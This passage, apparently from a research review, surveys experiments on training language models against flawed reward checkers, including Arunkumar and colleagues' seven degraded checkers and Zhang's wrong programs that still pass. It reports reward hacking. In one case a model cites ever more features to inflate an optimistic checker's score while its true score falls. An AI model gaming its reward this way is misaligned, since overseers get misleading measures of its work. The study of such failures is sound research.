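The wrong programs that passed didn't become more common either. They made up about 15% of all rewarded programs at both the start and the end, and their share didn't grow when training continued to 800 steps. Untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. In the group of errors that Zhang examined most closely, all 55 wrong programs were different, which suggests that the model wasn't settling on a trick.

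Zhang's audit before training predicted which tasks would have the problem. On the tasks it flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the others. The results were similar for two other small models.

### Seven degraded checkers

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) looked for a measurement that predicts the damage from training against a flawed checker. In their task, a model explains why a set of security rules allowed or blocked an action by citing the decisive features of the situation. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can identify those features exactly and score the explanation from 0 to 1. The researchers degraded this exact checker in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version, using the exact checker to measure the true score.

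Each checker's selection error was measured before training. This is the probability that the checker gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. A checker was also classed as optimistic if its scores were higher on average than the exact checker's. The model's true score before training was 0.73.

| Checker | Selection error | True score after training | Outcome |
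|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84–0.91 | Improved |
| Ignores unnecessary features | 0.21 | 0.64–0.67 | Exploited |
| Rewards only finding the decisive features | 0.13 | 0.69 | Exploited |
| Scores only the allow-or-block answer | 0.50 | 0.71 | Learned almost nothing |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.14 | 0.65–0.68 | Signal diluted |
| Lacks one security rule | 0.02–0.04 | 0.84–0.88 | Unharmed |
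| Confuses related features | 0.03 | 0.81–0.84 | Little or no harm |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.09 | 0.87 | Unharmed |

The first two degraded checkers scored answers too high, and the model exploited them by citing more and more features. With the checker that ignored unnecessary features, it ended up citing seven or eight when about three mattered. Its reward on new cases averaged 0.94 while its true score fell. The checker that scored only the final answer soon gave every answer full marks, so on 137 of 150 steps the model had no difference between answers to learn from.

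The last three checkers scored explanations inaccurately but mostly ranked them correctly, and this kind of training uses the ranking. Selection error and optimism together therefore predicted the kind of outcome better than the size of the scoring error did.

The audits didn't predict how much harm a checker would do. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, a different model and different settings. The checker that ignores unnecessary features did harm in all ten repeat runs, clearly in seven. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference.

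### Why the results differ

*Checking the Checkers*, which reviews 58 studies, concludes that harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. This explains the contrast between Plesner's random reversals, which give the model nothing to learn, and Egashira's trigger words. It may also explain why Zhang's lasting errors did so little harm. A wrong program that passes one MBPP task is useless on the next, whereas a trigger word earned a reward on every task.

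Model size is a less likely explanation for that last contrast, because Egashira's smaller model was close in size to Zhang's (1.7 billion parameters versus 1.5 billion) and trained for a similar number of steps (500 versus 400).

The two experiments also differed in how much training could improve the models. Egashira's models could gain 70 percentage points from clean training, while Zhang's gained only about 2 on the held-out tasks, whichever tests they trained on. Zhang's result doesn't exclude a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of that gain. The result therefore puts an upper bound on the damage in a setting where training achieved little, and that bound may not apply where training achieves a lot.

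Error rates from different papers don't always measure the same thing. When Arunkumar's checker misread 15% of features, it got at least one of the ten features wrong in about 80% of explanations. That was much heavier noise than reversing 15% of groups in Plesner's experiment. Training settings matter too. The same 15% noise lowered the true score to 0.08 when training omitted a standard limit on the size of each update.

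Few of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one above 32 billion parameters, and 44 used one from the Qwen family. A more capable model could find errors that these models never reached, so a leak that was harmless at 1.5 billion parameters may not stay harmless at larger sizes. The review recommends measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, since the outputs audited beforehand may no longer resemble what the model produces.
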